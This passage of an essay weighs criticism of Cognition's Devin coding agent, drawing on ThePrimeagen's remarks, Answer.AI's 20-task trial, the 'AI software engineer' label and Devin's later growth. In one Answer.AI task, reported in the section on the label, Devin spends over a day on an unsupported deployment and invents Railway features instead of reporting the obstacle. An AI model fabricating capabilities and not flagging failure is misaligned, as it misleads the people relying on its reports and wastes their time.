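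He always ended up rewriting the result and wishing he had got better at Tailwind, a toolkit for styling web pages, and written the code himself. "I feel like I'm not saving anything yet", he said. By that account, Devin failed even as a tool, at least for him. But he gave no count of tasks or hours, and his examples were visual work on web pages, where a fussy programmer may well rewrite a colleague's code too.

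His other complaint was that he wanted "an intern that cares". An intern who builds a page may come back later with a better design, or return to a piece of code that turned out badly. A language model, he said, completes the task to whatever level it understood and leaves it there. Fridman objected that this would be easy to imitate by having the model check repeatedly whether it could improve the work, and thought the hard part was knowing when to stop. ThePrimeagen admitted that he was "asking way too much".

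Nutshell's *The Controversy Surrounding Devon AI*, a machine-made summary of a YouTube video, describes a critic who sounds a lot like ThePrimeagen. The speaker had paid $1,000 over two months, given Devin about 100 tasks, and thought Cognition should have sold it as a tool that makes developers 20–30% more productive. The speaker also complained that language models don't care about their work the way junior developers do. But the summary doesn't identify the speaker, the video has not been found, and any regular viewer of ThePrimeagen could have picked up the point about caring from him. The summary also gives Devin's benchmark score as 18.86%, which is five points too high. So neither the 100 tasks nor the alternative sales pitch can be attributed to ThePrimeagen.

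The pitch was sensible. If an engineer costs an employer $10,000 a month, a $500-a-month tool pays for itself with a 5% gain in output. ThePrimeagen's experience suggests that even this smaller claim would have needed testing.

### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

Husain and colleagues at Answer.AI, an AI research company, spent a month testing Devin on 20 tasks from their own work and published the results in January 2025. Devin failed 14 tasks and succeeded at 3, and the other 3 results were inconclusive.

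Devin succeeded at the first task, which was to copy data from a database in Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation for both services, guided the user through the menus for setting up access, and wrote a working script. This took about an hour, but only a few minutes of the user's time.

Another task was to collect an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar, using a tool that controls a web browser. Devin got stuck trying to extract the data from the pages' code and never recovered. This task was probably harder than the one involving Notion and Google Sheets, though the two sound about equally hard. Notion and Google Sheets have documented interfaces for programs, while Google Scholar has none and tries to block automated visitors.

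Husain and colleagues could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. Their list of tasks does hint at one:

| Kind of task | Succeeded | Failed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code or content | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Devin succeeded at none of the nine tasks that involved existing work. That would be damaging if it held generally, because engineers spend much of their time on code that somebody else wrote. But Devin succeeded at only three of the 20 tasks, and if those successes fell at random, all three would be among the other 11 tasks about one time in seven. The authors were right not to read much into the pattern.

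The failures also took a lot of time. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts to add a feature, gave up, and wrote it in about 90 minutes. If an engineer needs time *t* to do a task alone and time *s* to brief Devin and check its work, and Devin succeeds with probability *p*, then an engineer who redoes every failure spends *s* + (1 − *p*)*t* on average. Delegating therefore saves time only if *s* < *pt*. At a success rate of 3 in 20, briefing and checking must take less than 13.5 minutes for delegating a 90-minute feature to save time on average.

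The lack of a pattern was such a problem because an engineer who knew in advance which tasks would succeed could do much better than this. Whitaker thought the tasks Devin could do were so small and well defined that he might as well do them himself, which is close to what ThePrimeagen found.

The trial put Devin at some disadvantage, since at least three of the failures involved nbdev, an unusual system for writing software in notebooks that Answer.AI relies on. Husain said Devin struggled with it despite plenty of documentation and examples. But most companies have some odd internal tools, and the team graded generously elsewhere, counting a research task as a success although some of Devin's code was wrong.

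### The argument against the label

Critics who thought the name "AI software engineer" was misleading were relying on something like this argument:

1. A software engineer can be trusted to work unsupervised.
2. Devin could not.
3. The label led buyers and beginners to believe that it could.
4. So Cognition's marketing overstated the product.

ThePrimeagen did not make this argument in either of his long interviews. He didn't discuss the label when he talked about AI with Fridman, and Devin doesn't appear in freeCodeCamp's notes on the 2024 interview. The interviewer wrote that he agreed with ThePrimeagen that AI is "useful but over-hyped", which is close to this argument's conclusion but is about AI in general.

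He doesn't state the first premise in these interviews, and as worded it is false. Companies supervise junior engineers closely, and many have colleagues review the work of senior ones. His own standard was an intern, and interns get the most supervision. A better premise would be that an engineer's work is worth more than the supervision it takes, and that an engineer can tell when to stop and ask. Devin did badly by that standard too. When Answer.AI asked it to deploy several applications in a way the hosting service Railway doesn't support, it spent more than a day trying and invented features that Railway didn't have. A junior engineer might also have wasted a morning on this, but most would then have reported the problem.

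He comes much closer to the second premise. He told Fridman that AI gets code wrong "in a huge number of cases", and that programmers would have to step in regularly for quite some time. The best objection is that the user may be at fault. ThePrimeagen partly accepted this about AI assistants in general, blaming his trouble with them on his own "skill issues". Devin also did some jobs with almost no supervision. Another member of the Answer.AI team had it build a tracker for the positions of Jupiter and Saturn, entirely by phone. So the premise is too strong if it means that Devin could never work alone, but well supported if it means that a buyer in early 2025 couldn't rely on Devin to do so.

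The third premise is partly ThePrimeagen's. He objected to people telling the young to stop programming because, he said, anyone who follows this advice can never be better than the models they depend on. He allowed that following it might be a good bet for somebody who expected models to be vastly superior to humans within a year. But he was talking about AI enthusiasts as a group, and his example was a reply to a post on X. He did not blame Cognition or the label.

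There is little evidence that the label fooled paying customers. In its December update, Cognition told them to give feedback through review comments, which implies they would be reading the code, and a disappointed customer could cancel. Husain and colleagues had read the original claims, wondered whether Devin could deliver even half of them, and ran a test. Beginners were more vulnerable to the label, since they were choosing a career and couldn't judge the product. But they were hearing the same message from many other companies, so it would be very hard to tell how much Devin's label influenced them.

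The conclusion doesn't need the third premise, because an advertisement can overstate a product even if nobody believes it. Whether anyone believed the label affects how much harm it did.

ThePrimeagen did offer an argument on the separate question of whether AI will replace engineers at all. He argued that if people can program in ordinary language, more people will write software, and somebody will have to maintain it. He said every improvement in computing so far had produced more jobs. But maintenance may not need many more people if agents can do that too. Even if the profession grows, a company could still use an agent instead of hiring another engineer.

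### Devin in 2025 and 2026

Most of this evidence comes from the first few months of sale, and Devin has improved a great deal since, largely because the models it runs on improved. In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, a 2026 podcast interview, Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan recalled that adapting Devin to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in 2025, mostly meant removing parts Devin no longer needed. Cole Murray, who built an open-source rival, said the bigger change came in December 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, when an agent given a good enough specification could produce a finished pull request with very little difficulty.

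Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as writing that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In its introduction to the Yan interview, Latent Space wrote that the models "weren't good enough yet" in 2024, the year Devin launched, and that nobody, "including early Cognition", was sure what form such a product should take. Even these sympathetic sources largely agree with the people who said in 2024 that Devin wasn't ready.

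Devin's share of the commits (saved changes) in Cognition's repositories rose from 16% in January 2026 to 80% in March. Yan said that merged pull requests had increased sevenfold in two or three months, while the engineering staff grew by around 10%. Cognition has strong reasons to use its own product heavily and publicize the result, and commits are a crude measure, since a commit can be anything from a typo fix to a system redesign. Still, an increase of this size would be hard to explain if engineers were rewriting everything Devin produced, as ThePrimeagen had done a year earlier.

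Cognition was still hiring engineers, and they still had to decide what Devin should do, so the figures don't show that the company needed fewer of them. Yan and Murray also discussed why a project breaks down after about two weeks if no human reviews the agents' changes.

Ryan Carson, the sole founder of a company that makes software for family law firms, has gone further than that. In Lenny's Newsletter's *I spent $20,000 on Devin in a month*, he described running 15 Devin agents at once, which together produce about 40 pull requests a day. He has no quality-assurance team to check them and relies on automated review and recorded video walkthroughs before merging. This comes close to the strongest reading of the label, in which Devin replaces an engineer. But it is one enthusiast's account of a young company, where neglected code may not have had time to cause trouble. Carson was also still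 hiring a first human engineer, while spending on Devin at a rate of $240,000 a year.

Use of Devin has grown quickly outside Cognition too. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on GitHub, attributes about 256,000 public commits to Devin, nearly 5% of them from one week in October 2026. It warns that a merged change isn't necessarily correct.

The company's value has also risen. Mollman (2024), in *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation*, reported on its fundraising within weeks of the launch. About a year after the first demo, the investor Lonsdale, in *Ep 115*, said the company was valued at over $4 billion. Cognition bought Windsurf, a code editor with built-in agents, in July 2025 and announced a $1 billion funding round in 2026. The company's valuation is the weakest evidence for the label. The first valuation came before the public could buy Devin,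 and after a month of using it, Husain and colleagues concluded that valuations have very little to do with how useful a product is.

Cognition has changed how it describes Devin. In February 2026, it called Devin a "cloud agent platform", a much plainer name that is easier to defend. But the old claim persists. Contrary Research still described Devin as an autonomous AI software engineer in January, and Cognition promised in an April announcement that cloud agents "do the work while you're not there".

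### ThePrimeagen's later views

In March 2025 ThePrimeagen said he didn't find AI very useful for programming yet, but was thinking of spending two weeks in the AI editor Cursor to see whether it had improved. He also said that if agents became good enough, a programmer might start one on the front end of a project and another elsewhere, then review and correct the results as they came in. People now use Devin in much this way.

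In early 2026 ThePrimeagen published *99*, his own AI coding tool for the text editor Neovim. It lets a programmer ask a model to fill in one function or rewrite selected code. He wrote in its README that he wanted to limit AI to restricted areas of the code, and that people with more general requests should use opencode, an open-source coding agent. A later README, preserved in jellydn's copy of the project, describes the tool as an experiment in mixing AI with "tradcoding", or programming by hand, which he believed was "still very important".

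His other recent opinions are only available second-hand. *AI Amplifies Experience*, a machine-made summary of one of his videos, reports that he had feared AI was making his 20 years of practice worthless, but then decided the opposite. He reportedly argued that bad decisions pile up faster as code becomes easier to produce, so the experience to avoid them becomes more valuable. His example was an AI that proposed building its own version of the Chromium browser to solve a trivial web problem.

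YouTube Summaries' *Prime is right about AI* (2026) covers a May reply to ThePrimeagen by Theo, another programming YouTuber. Theo accepted most of ThePrimeagen's complaints, including that people submit sloppy AI code for others to review and that juniors who leave everything to an agent stop learning. He disagreed that agents do serious engineers more harm than good, arguing that experienced people get more done with them. The summary attributes the claim about harm to ThePrimeagen, but Theo may have put it more strongly than ThePrimeagen did.

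He has changed his mind about using AI in his editor, but apparently not about handing it whole tasks. In *99*, the programmer picks the function and the model fills it in, which is nearly the opposite of how Devin works. He has no known comments on Devin since March 2025, so it's unclear whether he has tried the versions released after the models improved, or whether they would save him time.
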